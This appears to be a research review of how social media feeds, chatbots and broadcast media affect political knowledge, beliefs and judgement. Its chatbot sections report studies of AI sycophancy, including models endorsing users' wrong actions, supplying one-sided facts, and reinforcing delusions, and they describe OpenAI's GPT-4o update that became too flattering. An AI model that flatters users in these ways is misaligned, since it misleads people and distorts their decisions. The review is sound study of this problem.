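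Leaving Facebook raised scores by 0.042 SD on another quiz, which mixed true statements with false ones that were circulating online. People became less likely to believe that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast, or that Hunter Biden's laptop proved his father had taken bribes from foreign powers. They believed the true statements as much as before, so they had not become more suspicious of everything. But the evidence for this gain is weaker than the evidence for the loss of news knowledge, because the gain fell short of the researchers' significance threshold after they corrected for the number of tests.

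Leaving Facebook may therefore reduce both false beliefs and knowledge, possibly for the same reason. People who don't open the app miss both the news and the rumours on it. This could happen without any change in how well they judge what they hear.

It is hard to say whether such a trade leaves people better informed. The researchers averaged the scores on these two quizzes with those on a third, about the candidates' policies, and found a drop of 0.033 SD, small enough to be due to chance. That average weights the three quizzes equally, but there is a case for giving false beliefs more weight. Someone who hasn't heard about the new justice can look it up in a minute, but being sure that the ballots were fake leaves a person seeing no need to look anything up.

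People who left Facebook didn't switch to better sources of information. The researchers tracked app use on the phones of participants who agreed to it. In the comparison group, these participants spent about 43 minutes a day in the Facebook app. Leaving Facebook added about ten minutes a day on Instagram and other social apps, but only about one minute on news apps. Leaving Instagram had no measurable effect on knowledge.

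Neither platform measurably affected polarization. The researchers could rule out a change in issue polarization of more than 0.04 SD, whereas the 2018 experiment had found a fall of 0.10 SD. They suggest the results may differ because political news from other sources was everywhere during the presidential race, or because the two surveys asked about different issues.

The researchers also scored each person's vote as 1 for Donald Trump, −1 for Joe Biden and 0 for anything else. Leaving Facebook lowered the average score by 0.026, as if 13 people in every 1,000 had switched from Trump to Biden. This result also narrowly missed the threshold. People's opinion of Trump hardly changed, and the researchers would have expected such a small change to lower the average score by only about 0.008.

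All these estimates come from an unusual group. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and fewer than one in 500 ended up in the main sample. The sample excludes anyone who wouldn't leave Facebook for $150, and Facebook may affect those people most.

### Results from other countries

Experiments have repeatedly found this loss of news knowledge. For *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024) paid people in France to leave Facebook during the 2022 presidential election. According to Scimex's *Deleting your Facebook may increase your well-being but reduce your political knowledge*, those who left knew less about politics and felt slightly better. Their polarization did not change.

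In Bosnia and Herzegovina, Nejla Asimovic and her colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for a week in July 2019, around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide. People who left thought less well of other ethnic groups than people who stayed, although the researchers had expected the break to improve relations between groups. The effect seemed to depend on how ethnically mixed a person's home area was. Facebook may be one of the few places where people whose neighbours all belong to their own group meet anyone from another.

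*Misinformation beyond traditional feeds* tested the effect of cutting back on WhatsApp, a messaging app with no ranked feed, in Brazil before the 2022 election. People who cut back saw fewer false rumours, but their beliefs did not become measurably more accurate.

Surveys give a less favourable picture of social media and knowledge than these experiments do. Van Aelst, Gehle and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in 18 Western countries and found that those who got news from social media typically knew less about politics and held more false beliefs. The experiments partly support the link with false beliefs but contradict the link with ignorance, since people who leave Facebook end up knowing less. People who know little about politics are probably more likely to rely on social media in the first place. A much broader experiment, CSMaP's *Testing the causal impact of social media reduction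 around the globe*, was under way in 23 countries in 2026. More than 8,000 people were due to cut their use for two weeks. The four main outcomes include news knowledge but not belief in false claims.

### Separating habit from lack of self-control

A person may use an app for two hours a day because she likes it, because she is used to it, or because she can't stick to her plan to stop after one hour. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, designed an experiment to distinguish these reasons. In the spring of 2020, they tracked the phones of about 2,000 American adults and measured how long each person spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The average at the start was 153 minutes a day.

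A random quarter of participants got a bonus of $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use did not return to normal as soon as the payments stopped, which suggests that habit played a part.

| Period | Reduction compared with people who got no bonus |
|---|---|
| Three weeks with the bonus | 56 minutes a day |
| The next three weeks | 19 minutes a day |
| The three weeks after that | 12 minutes a day |

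Separately, a randomly chosen 60% of participants got a tool for setting their own daily limit on each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and most people couldn't override a limit immediately. Although nobody paid them to use the tool, 78% set limits that actually restricted them and kept them to the end. People who always stop when they mean to would have no use for such limits. Over the first three weeks, the tool reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day. The economists interpreted this as the direct effect of temptation, the extra time people spend in the moment that they wouldn't have chosen in advance.

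Temptation also has an indirect effect, because giving in today strengthens tomorrow's habit. The bonus shows how strongly. A cut of 56 minutes led to a cut of 19 minutes in the next period, so each minute carried over 19 ÷ 56 = 0.34 minutes. The later fall from 19 to 12 implies that about 30% of a habit survives each three-week period. An extra minute a day, kept up for good, therefore adds this much through habit:

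0.34 + 0.10 + 0.03 + … ≈ 0.49 minutes

Those 0.49 minutes strengthen the habit in turn, so the total is:

1 + 0.49 + 0.24 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 1.96 minutes

Multiplying the direct effect by this figure gives 24.3 × 1.96 ≈ 48 minutes a day, or 31% of the 153 minutes of daily use. On this estimate, people would use these apps about a third less if they had no trouble with self-control.

The experiment measured the 24 minutes directly, but the other half of the estimate comes from the model, and one result doesn't fit it. If habits weaken as people cut down, the limits should have reduced use by more as the weeks passed, but they reduced it by slightly less. The researchers suggest that people's motivation to use the limits may have faded. They also helped participants set limits that matched their stated ideals, and expect that the same tool would have a smaller effect in an app without this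 help. On the other hand, they assumed that the limits removed all temptation, and most of their alternative assumptions gave a figure higher than 31%.

Participants also vary widely around this average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The participants were 34 years old on average, and the six apps did not include TikTok. Short videos have since spread across most platforms, so the average could be higher now.

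### Overuse without false belief

These results fit Kleinberg and colleagues' picture of a user with two selves, but they don't show that people misjudged themselves by much. Participants who got neither treatment underestimated their future use by only about 6 minutes a day, or 4%. In the model, people foresaw roughly three quarters of their own temptation. They also predicted quite accurately how long the effect of the bonus would last, so they understood that the apps were habit-forming.

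Participants' beliefs about their habit were roughly correct, but they mostly failed to act on them. People who knew that a bonus was coming in three weeks could have made it easier to earn by cutting down early. They cut down only about 12% as much as the model predicts for someone who takes full account of habit.

A time limit would help someone who scrolls past midnight against her own wishes. But someone who believed the rumour about fraudulent ballots in 2020 may have been using Facebook exactly as much as she wanted to, and a limit would have helped her only if it happened to cut the time when she would have seen the rumour.

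Overuse could still harm reasoning by weakening people's attention. The bonus raised well-being by 0.09 SD, mainly because people reported concentrating better and being less easily distracted. Happiness, anxiety and depression did not measurably change. But people rated their own concentration and were not tested on it. Longer breaks haven't produced larger gains in well-being. The policy brief cites a 2025 paper in which five extra weeks off Facebook or Instagram improved a similar index by about 0.05 SD.

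### Paying for everyone to leave

Some people keep using a platform that they wish did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 US college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. The students first priced leaving on their own, then leaving when the other participants at their university had also been offered money to leave, and finally having every participant's account deactivated at once, including their own. The researchers said they would carry out the mass deactivation if two thirds of the university's students signed up.

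| Average active user's price for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| Leaving when others have had the same offer | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| Everyone leaving together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The first and last rows can both be true. If a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to a student, being on TikTok with everybody else is worth −$24, since she would pay $24 for everyone to leave. She wants another $55 to leave alone, so being the only one off it is worth −$24 − $55 = −$79. She stays because −$24 is better than −$79, even though she would prefer $0. Most TikTok users (60%) and nearly half of Instagram users (46%) would pay for everyone to leave. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report in *Product market traps in social media* that the average payment for a campus without TikTok rises to $43 when students who don't use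 it are included.

The researchers asked the same questions about map apps to check whether the students simply disliked technology companies or liked the idea of other people putting down their phones. For map apps, the students wanted payment even when everyone would lose access. Other doubts remain, because only about half of the people who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of the mass deactivation happening at about 45%. However, those who thought it more likely were even keener to see the platform go.

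Each student in a trap like this may be acting sensibly, given what the others do, so the trap doesn't require weak self-control or a false belief. When the researchers asked why students used a platform they would rather not have, the most common answer was fear of missing out. Students may be right about how much they would miss, or they may overestimate it, as the 2018 Facebook users perhaps did. The researchers mention both possibilities but didn't test which is right.

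The trap also affected participants in the deactivation experiments, who missed out because they left while their friends stayed. If everyone left at once, well-being might improve by more than 0.09 SD.

### Australia's ban for under-16s

Australia has come closest to removing social media from a whole age group. Since 10 December 2025, platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. The country's internet regulator, eSafety, is following more than 4,000 children and their parents for over two years, using surveys, interviews and smartphone data that families volunteer. Its first report, *Early days, early insights* (2026), covers the first three months.

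So far the ban has reduced children's social media use very little. Account ownership fell from 52% to 42%, and most children aged 10 to 15 were using social media as often as before, according to FBC News' *Most Australian teens still on social media* (2026). The Next Web's *Most Australian teens are still on social media* reports that the share using it at all fell only from 86% to 81%. If giving up social media improved a child's well-being by 0.1 SD and 5 children in 100 gave it up, the average would rise by 0.005 SD, which is too little for a study of 4,000 children to detect. An early finding of no benefit would therefore reflect weak enforcement more than the effects of social media.

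If enforcement improves, the ban could provide evidence that the American experiments cannot. It applies to children, lasts for years, and covers their friends too, so a child who leaves is less likely to be the only one missing out. But the government didn't choose at random which children to ban, and other things in their lives will change over two years.

Most of the evaluation's measures concern well-being, so even a large improvement wouldn't show whether the children believed fewer false claims or judged evidence better. eSafety could get some evidence on this by adding a short test to each survey that asks children to tell true claims from false ones. It could then compare the results of children who have just turned 16, and may open accounts, with those of children a few months younger, who still can't.

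## Experiments on flattery by chatbots

Unlike a feed, which has to find posts that please its user, a chatbot can write pleasing replies tailored to them. If a man tells it he plans to open a candle shop, it can praise the plan in detail within seconds. Researchers disagree about how such praise affects people's judgement. Some have found that it makes people surer of themselves and less willing to apologise, but a study of 30 kinds of decision found that people judged more accurately after talking to a chatbot that measurably flattered them.

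### Empty praise from a computer

*Silicon Sycophants* (1997), by BJ Fogg and Clifford Nass of Stanford, tested flattery by computers long before chatbots could hold a conversation. In the experiment, 41 people worked on a task with a computer. Some received praise that they believed reflected the quality of their work, others received praise that they knew was unrelated to it, and the rest received neutral comments.

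People who knew the praise was empty still felt better, rated their own performance higher and liked the computer more than people who got neutral comments did. They reacted much like those who thought the praise was sincere. One likely reason is that people enjoy thinking well of themselves, and a compliment helps them do so even if they don't trust its source.

The higher ratings are a small sign of damaged judgement, because the empty praise contained no information about how well these people had done. But each group had only about 14 people, so the experiment is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

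### How training on approval produces flattery

Developers first train a chatbot to predict text, then adjust it towards answers that people rate highly, which can teach it to flatter. When a chatbot praises a user's plan, the user usually rates the reply before finding out how the plan turns out, so the rating can't correct the praise if the plan was bad.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the chatbot had become too flattering. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It said that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

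The update had looked good in OpenAI's automated tests, and the users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway. None of its checks before release measured flattery. A trial that measures whether users like a chatbot can't catch this problem, since users' approval caused it.

OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account doesn't show how much the clicks contributed. Researchers at the University of Oxford ran a cleaner test by training chatbots to be warmer and comparing them with the originals. According to the university's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026), the warmer versions made 10 to 30 percentage points more errors on tasks such as giving medical advice and correcting conspiracy claims. They were also more likely to agree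 with users' false beliefs. The researchers hadn't trained them to agree, so developers can apparently make a chatbot flatter users just by aiming for a friendly tone.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

A chatbot that changes its answer when a user objects isn't always flattering the user, who may be right. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) describes a test of three chatbots on mathematics and medicine that found "sycophantic behaviour" in 58% of cases. That figure includes cases in which the chatbot replaced a wrong answer with a right one. It replaced a right answer with a wrong one in only about 15% of cases.

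Questions about personal life seldom have an agreed answer, so Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared the replies of 11 AI models with those of people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They used about 3,000 requests for advice that advice columnists or Reddit users had already answered, and measured how often each reply endorsed what the person had done or planned to do. In one Reddit post, someone who had found no bins in a park asked whether it was wrong to leave their rubbish hanging on a tree. The top human answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home. According to The Decoder, GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

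Cheng and colleagues summarise their results by saying that AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The figure is in percentage points, although the wording suggests a relative increase and Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported it as one. On the requests for advice, humans endorsed the action in 39% of the replies that took a clear stand. The models did so in about 87%, which is 48 points higher and more than twice the human rate.

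The figure of 49 appears to be the average across three sets of questions, and only the first set, requests for advice, provides a fair comparison with people. The second set consisted of 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases, while the human rate was zero because the researchers had chosen only posts with that verdict. The third set contained statements about harmful acts such as lying or forging a signature. The models endorsed 47% of these, with no human rate for comparison.

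Most replies to the requests for advice took no clear stand, and the researchers left them out. In a preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) list how many replies of each kind they collected. If the unclear replies are included, humans explicitly endorsed the action in 12% of replies and the models in about 25%. The gap shrinks to 13 points, but the models still endorse users about twice as often. The human answers came from strangers and professional columnists, who may be blunter than a friend.

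### Who was right in the quarrel?

Cheng and colleagues then tested whether flattery changes how people see their own quarrels. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute. In one, a man tells his family at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Reddit users had judged that the person whose role the participant took was in the wrong in every case. Participants read an AI reply that either took their side or criticised them, then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising.

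In a third experiment, people described a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

| Experiment | People | Felt more in the right after flattery | Less willing to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | 2.04 points | 1.45 points |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 1.53 points | 1.03 points |
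| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | 1.04 points | 0.49 points |

The ratings ran from 1 to 7, so these are large effects for a single conversation. Participants who imagined a dispute also wrote a message to the other person. They apologised or admitted fault in 75% of messages after reading criticism, but in only 50% after reading flattery. A friendly tone made no difference to how right people felt, and neither did labelling the advice as AI or human. People rated the same advice lower when it was labelled as AI, but it influenced them just as much.

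However, the comparison chatbot in the live chats was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", while staying polite. The experiment therefore can't show whether flattery raised people's ratings of themselves or criticism lowered them. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

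The live chats also provide no way to check who was right. The researchers chose kinds of quarrel in which either side could reasonably be defended, so some of the people who felt more in the right may have been correct. In the imagined disputes, flattery did move people away from the Reddit verdict, which is the best available standard, though it is only one online community's opinion.

The flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person's point of view. This suggests that it may have misled people partly by leaving things out.

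### One-sided facts about politics

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 people had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control, one with a version the researchers had told to validate the user's views, one with a version told to challenge them, and one with the ordinary version. A fourth group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

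According to Iyer, the flattering chatbot made people's opinions 2.68 percentage points more extreme than those in the comparison group and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. The challenging chatbot made opinions 2.28 points less extreme, and Rathje and colleagues report that it also reduced certainty. The ordinary version of GPT-4o did not significantly change how extreme people's opinions were, although the researchers had expected it to.

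The third experiment separated the two parts of flattery by having some chatbots give facts that supported or opposed the user's view, while others only agreed or disagreed. The facts accounted for most of the effect on opinions, and the validation explained why people enjoyed the conversation. Validation alone may therefore do little to change political beliefs, at least in one short chat.

A supporting fact can be a good reason to become more confident, but not if the chatbot has left out the opposing facts and the user doesn't realise it. Participants generally saw the flattering chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased, although the researchers had given both kinds a slanted task. These mistaken views are clearer evidence of damaged judgement than the shift of about three points in participants' opinions, because those opinions have no right answer.

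The flattering chatbots also made people more likely to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Some people who do this are right, but a chatbot that has just started a conversation with someone has little basis for raising her opinion of herself.

### Why agreement teaches nothing

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) worked out what happens when a chatbot gives people examples that fit what they already think. As in Chandra and colleagues' simulation, the user reasons perfectly but wrongly believes the examples are a fair sample.

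Call the user's current belief in a rule p(rule). She mentions one rule to the chatbot, and p(rule) is also the chance that she picks that one. The chatbot then shows her an example that fits the rule she mentioned. Her chance of seeing a particular example is therefore:

chance of example = Σ p(example if the rule is true) × p(rule)

The sum covers every rule she might have mentioned. She doesn't know that the chatbot picked the example to suit her, so she updates her belief in each rule in the usual way:

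new belief in a rule = p(example if that rule is true) × p(that rule) ÷ Σ p(example if the rule is true) × p(rule)

The sum she divides by is the same as the chance of seeing the example. To find her average new belief, we multiply her belief after each possible example by the chance of that example, then add up the results. The two sums cancel, which leaves:

average new belief = Σ p(example if that rule is true) × p(that rule) = p(that rule)

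The second sum covers all possible examples, whose probabilities under any one rule add up to 1, so her average new belief is the same as her old one. Across many users like her, the conversation doesn't bring beliefs closer to the truth on average.

Individual users still become more confident. Suppose Lena has seen 2-4-6 and is trying to guess the rule that produces such sets of three numbers. She is 70% sure that the rule is "even numbers going up by two" and 30% sure that it is "any even numbers", which is correct. Suppose also that one in five sets produced by the correct rule goes up by two.

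| What the flattering chatbot shows | Chance | Lena's new belief in the wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| A set that goes up by two, such as 8-10-12 | 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 76% | 0.7 ÷ 0.76 = 92% |
| Another even set, such as 2-8-14 | 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% | 0% |

The average of her new beliefs is 0.76 × 92%, which is still 70%. But she will probably see a set that goes up by two and become 92% sure of the wrong rule. A second such set would make her 98% sure. If 100 people in her position continued, about 70 would end up certain of the wrong rule. An impartial chatbot would draw its sets from the correct rule, so each set would have an 80% chance of showing her the mistake, and she would have a 99% chance of finding it within three sets.

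### Finding the rule with a chatbot's help

Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people using a version of the psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 number puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them and rated how likely their guess was to be right. A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 then showed them another set of numbers, and they guessed again, for three rounds in total. The correct rule was that all three numbers must be even.

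| How the chatbot behaved | People who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Showed random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Showed sets that contradicted the person's guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the person's thinking | 11.8% |
| Showed sets that fitted the person's guess | 8.4% |
| Ran the game with no instructions about which sets to show | 5.9% |

People using the default chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot confirmed their guesses, and their confidence rose by a similar amount. This is some of the most direct evidence that a chatbot can undermine reasoning, since people became more confident without getting closer to the truth.

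People shown random examples found the rule more often than people who used the default chatbot, by 24 percentage points (plausible range 13 to 34). More people dropped out of the random group than out of any other, and 16% of the group gave no final rating. If all of those people had failed to find the rule, the group's success rate would still have been about 25%, four times that of the default chatbot group. The other differences are less certain. For example, people who saw sets that contradicted their guess did not do significantly better than those who saw sets that confirmed it.

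The main problem seems to have been the default chatbot's choice of examples, not praise. The chatbot that researchers told to make people feel intelligent had twice the success rate of the default one, though the small numbers make that comparison rough. In Rathje and colleagues' third experiment, one-sided facts likewise did more than validation to change opinions.

The puzzle also makes a helper that confirms guesses unusually unhelpful, because most people's first guess is a narrower version of the correct rule. Every example that fits the narrow rule also fits the broad one, so confirming examples can't reveal the mistake. Batista and Griffiths point out that looking for confirming examples is often sensible, particularly when what someone is looking for is rare. Participants had no other source of evidence, and no group worked on the puzzle without a chatbot.

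### Three weeks of advice

Most of these experiments lasted a single session. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Every other day, participants in three groups discussed personal matters such as relationships or career decisions with a chatbot that agreed with them, stayed impartial or challenged them, depending on the group. A fourth group had no chatbot. Cheng and colleagues' experiments lacked an impartial chatbot for comparison.

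Participants who used the flattering chatbot felt more understood than those who used the impartial one and were more inclined to act on their chatbot's advice. They still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale (0.19 SD) than in the impartial group. They were also less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with other people.

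The effects on judgement were much weaker. The flattering chatbot did not make people measurably more certain of their views than the impartial one did. It had almost no effect on intellectual humility (0.01 SD), the readiness to accept that one might be wrong. It also did not significantly raise how highly people rated themselves relative to the average person, whereas the short political conversations in Rathje and colleagues' experiments did.

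Ibrahim and colleagues ran a separate experiment on quarrels, with 1,099 participants. After one conversation, people who had talked to a flattering chatbot blamed the other person in the quarrel no more than people who had talked to an impartial one, and considered that person's perspective just as much. This suggests that some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found came from the critical chatbot. The experiment isn't a direct replication, because blaming someone else is different from feeling in the right.

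Flattery could still harm judgement indirectly. A friend who knows both people in a quarrel can say when someone is being unfair, and a person who takes fewer problems to friends will hear this less often. Three weeks may be too short for that to affect the person's beliefs. The chatbots in this study also kept no memory of earlier conversations, whereas a chatbot with such a memory could tailor its flattery more closely to its user.

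### Thirty decisions with a flattering adviser

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked whether talking to a chatbot changes the choices people make. They used 30 tasks that other economists had assembled, so they couldn't pick tasks that would favour a particular result. The tasks included investing money, forecasting the stock market and deciding how much to give to a stranger. Each of the 1,500 participants did ten of the tasks.

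Participants first said which way they were leaning, for example towards giving the stranger little or a lot. They then talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to one instructed to be more flattering, or had no conversation. Then they made their decision.

The ordinary chatbot flattered people. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the person's leaning, and it gave 63% more supporting than opposing arguments overall. It was more agreeable than disagreeable in all 30 tasks.

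The chatbot narrowed the gap between the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 SD, whereas entrenching their views would have widened it. In the giving task, suppose that people who lean towards generosity give $5 on average without a chatbot, that the others give $2, and that the SD is $2. A reduction of 0.22 SD would shrink the gap from $3 to $2.56. The chatbot significantly narrowed the gap in ten of the 30 tasks and widened it in one.

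A narrower gap isn't always an improvement, because a chatbot that gave everyone the same bad advice would also narrow it. But on the tasks that had correct answers, the ordinary chatbot raised accuracy by 0.12 SD and confidence by 0.14 SD. This is better than the result in the number puzzle, where confidence rose without any gain in accuracy. However, average rises on two different scales don't show whether each person's confidence was justified.

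Conlon and Schwardmann described the tasks to 249 researchers, and 82% predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart. Only 10% expected it to bring them together as much as it did.

Instructions to flatter more made the chatbot 59 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. This reduced the chatbot's moderating effect, so flattery did influence people. But people who talked to this chatbot did not end up measurably further apart than people who had no conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that the useful information in the ordinary chatbot's advice outweighed the effect of its flattery.

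### Why the results differ

| Study | Chatbot | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Told to approve | Chatbot told to disapprove | People felt more in the right |
| Rathje and colleagues | Told to validate | Chat about cats and dogs | Opinions more extreme and certain |
| Rathje and colleagues | Default | Chat about cats and dogs | No significant change in extremity |
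| Batista and Griffiths | Default | Random examples | Far fewer people found the rule |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Told to agree | Impartial chatbot | No measurable change in certainty or humility |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Default | No chatbot | Choices closer together, answers more accurate |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Told to flatter more | No chatbot | Choices no further apart |

Much of the conflict comes from the studies' different comparison groups. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering adviser with no adviser, while Batista and Griffiths compared one with an impartial source of examples. A flattering adviser could be better than none and still be worse than an impartial source.

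The tasks matter too. In a task about probability or investment, the chatbot can give the user information she lacks while flattering her. In a quarrel, it has only her side of the story. People may also be less willing to change their view of a quarrel or of gun control than a first guess about an unfamiliar economic task. Conlon and Schwardmann reply that the experts knew which tasks they were making predictions about and still expected harm.

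Telling a chatbot to flatter may matter less than it seems. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models and found that their ordinary chatbot flattered about as much as the average model, while their more flattering one flattered much more. But when Cheng and colleagues gave their participants' conversations to the standard versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5, these models endorsed the users about as often as the chatbot instructed to approve. Standard models may therefore flatter people more about quarrels than about investments.

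The experiments also differed in what they measured. Cheng and colleagues measured how people felt about a quarrel and what they intended to do, Rathje and colleagues measured opinions, and Conlon and Schwardmann measured choices.

The experiments mostly agree that a more flattering chatbot is worse for people's judgement than a less flattering one, though Ibrahim and colleagues found little difference. They don't show that talking to an ordinary chatbot leaves people worse off than not using one, and the best evidence on that question suggests the opposite. The biggest gap in the evidence concerns personal advice. Researchers could randomly assign people with a current quarrel to discuss it with an ordinary chatbot or to think about it alone for 20 minutes. They could then ask each participant to predict how the other person would describe the quarrel, and check the prediction with that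 person.

### Do people want to be flattered?

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to use the chatbot again. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one impartial, one flattering and one challenging, and 55% chose to continue with the flattering one. They mostly chose it because they felt it understood them best and found it easiest to talk to. Burton and colleagues' participants similarly preferred the feed that misled them.

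Yet Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may like some flattery but dislike it once it makes a chatbot less helpful. If so, companies have a reason to keep chatbots flattering but not to keep increasing the flattery, which fits the finding that newer models were not becoming steadily more flattering. Such a dislike may also help explain why OpenAI's update lasted only a few days.

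### Delusions and other severe cases

A few people have come to serious harm after long conversations with chatbots that agreed with them. Futurism reports lawsuits against OpenAI and Google over financial ruin, psychological harm and deaths, but says such extreme cases may be rare. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes an analysis of chat logs in which chatbots frequently reinforced delusional and even dangerous beliefs. Everyone in that analysis had delusions, so it can't show how common the problem is among other users. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their messages. At the 900 million weekly users that Conlon and Schwardmann cite for February 2026, that would be about 630,000 people. Many of them would have been ill anyway,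 and neither this rate nor individual clinical reports can show how often a chatbot caused or worsened a delusion. The short experiments can't show this either, because a harm that affects one user in a thousand would probably affect only one or two people in a study of 1,500.

### Chatbots that argue

A chatbot can also change people's minds by arguing against them. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024) that a short conversation with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they had endorsed by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. The chatbot answered each person's own reasons with evidence, so people were responding to evidence as they should. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) cites the Financial Times' data editor, who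 argues that AI tends to move users towards mainstream and expert opinion. But chatbots can also persuade people of false claims. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain, that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A chatbot that argues with people must also keep them using it, and the participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments consistently preferred the one that agreed with them.

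## Comparison with radio, television and political advertising

People worried about what radio and television would do to the public's judgement long before companies began ranking feeds. Economists have estimated how much particular stations changed votes and, in one case, how many people a station drew into mass killing. To compare those results with the experiments on feeds, we need a measure that accounts for how many people a message reached and how many of them already agreed with it.

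### The persuasion rate

The persuasion rate, the share of unconvinced people whom a message wins over, allows for both. The economists DellaVigna and Kaplan, in *The Fox News Effect* (2007), used it to compare a television channel with newspapers, advertisements and door-to-door canvassing. The formula is:

persuasion rate = (change in outcome ÷ change in exposure) ÷ (1 − share already persuaded)

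*Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2010), a review of this research, illustrates the two divisions with an example. Suppose a campaign posts leaflets urging people to vote, and turnout rises by only 1 percentage point. If 10% of people got a leaflet and 80% were going to vote anyway, the campaign could have persuaded at most 2% of people to vote, and it persuaded half of them: 0.01 ÷ 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 50%.

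The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues can supply a rate for a feed. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 19.6% of those who stayed on it called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithm. The reported difference, before rounding, is 5.5 points. If everyone used the feed they were supposed to, exposure changed by 100 points:

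0.055 ÷ 1 ÷ (1 − 0.196) = 6.8%

So about 7% of the people who would not otherwise have held this view came to hold it because of the algorithm. In fact only about 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed. If that was true of each group, 85% of one group used the algorithm and so did 15% of the other, a difference of 70 points:

0.055 ÷ 0.70 ÷ (1 − 0.196) = 9.8%

This estimate is still rough. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.8 to 10.2 points, so even the lower figure of 7% could be anything from 1% to 13%. The estimate also depends on which question we choose. Using negative views of Ukraine's president gives a rate of 11% by the first method, while using partisanship gives a rate near zero, because the algorithm had no measurable effect on it. Among people who were already using the algorithm, those who kept it were only 1 point more likely to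 condemn the investigations than those who switched it off, a rate of about 1% that chance could easily explain.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow warn that the rate varies with the message, the audience and what people believed beforehand. It also does not distinguish voters who learned something true from voters who were misled.

### Fox News

Rupert Murdoch launched Fox News, a conservative news channel, in October 1996. Cable companies had room for only so many channels and added it in different years, so neighbouring towns often differed in whether they could get it. DellaVigna and Kaplan compared 9,256 towns, about a fifth of which had Fox by November 2000. The Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in the towns with Fox than in those without it. The towns with Fox had not been moving towards the Republicans before it arrived, so cable companies probably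 had not chosen them because they were becoming more conservative.

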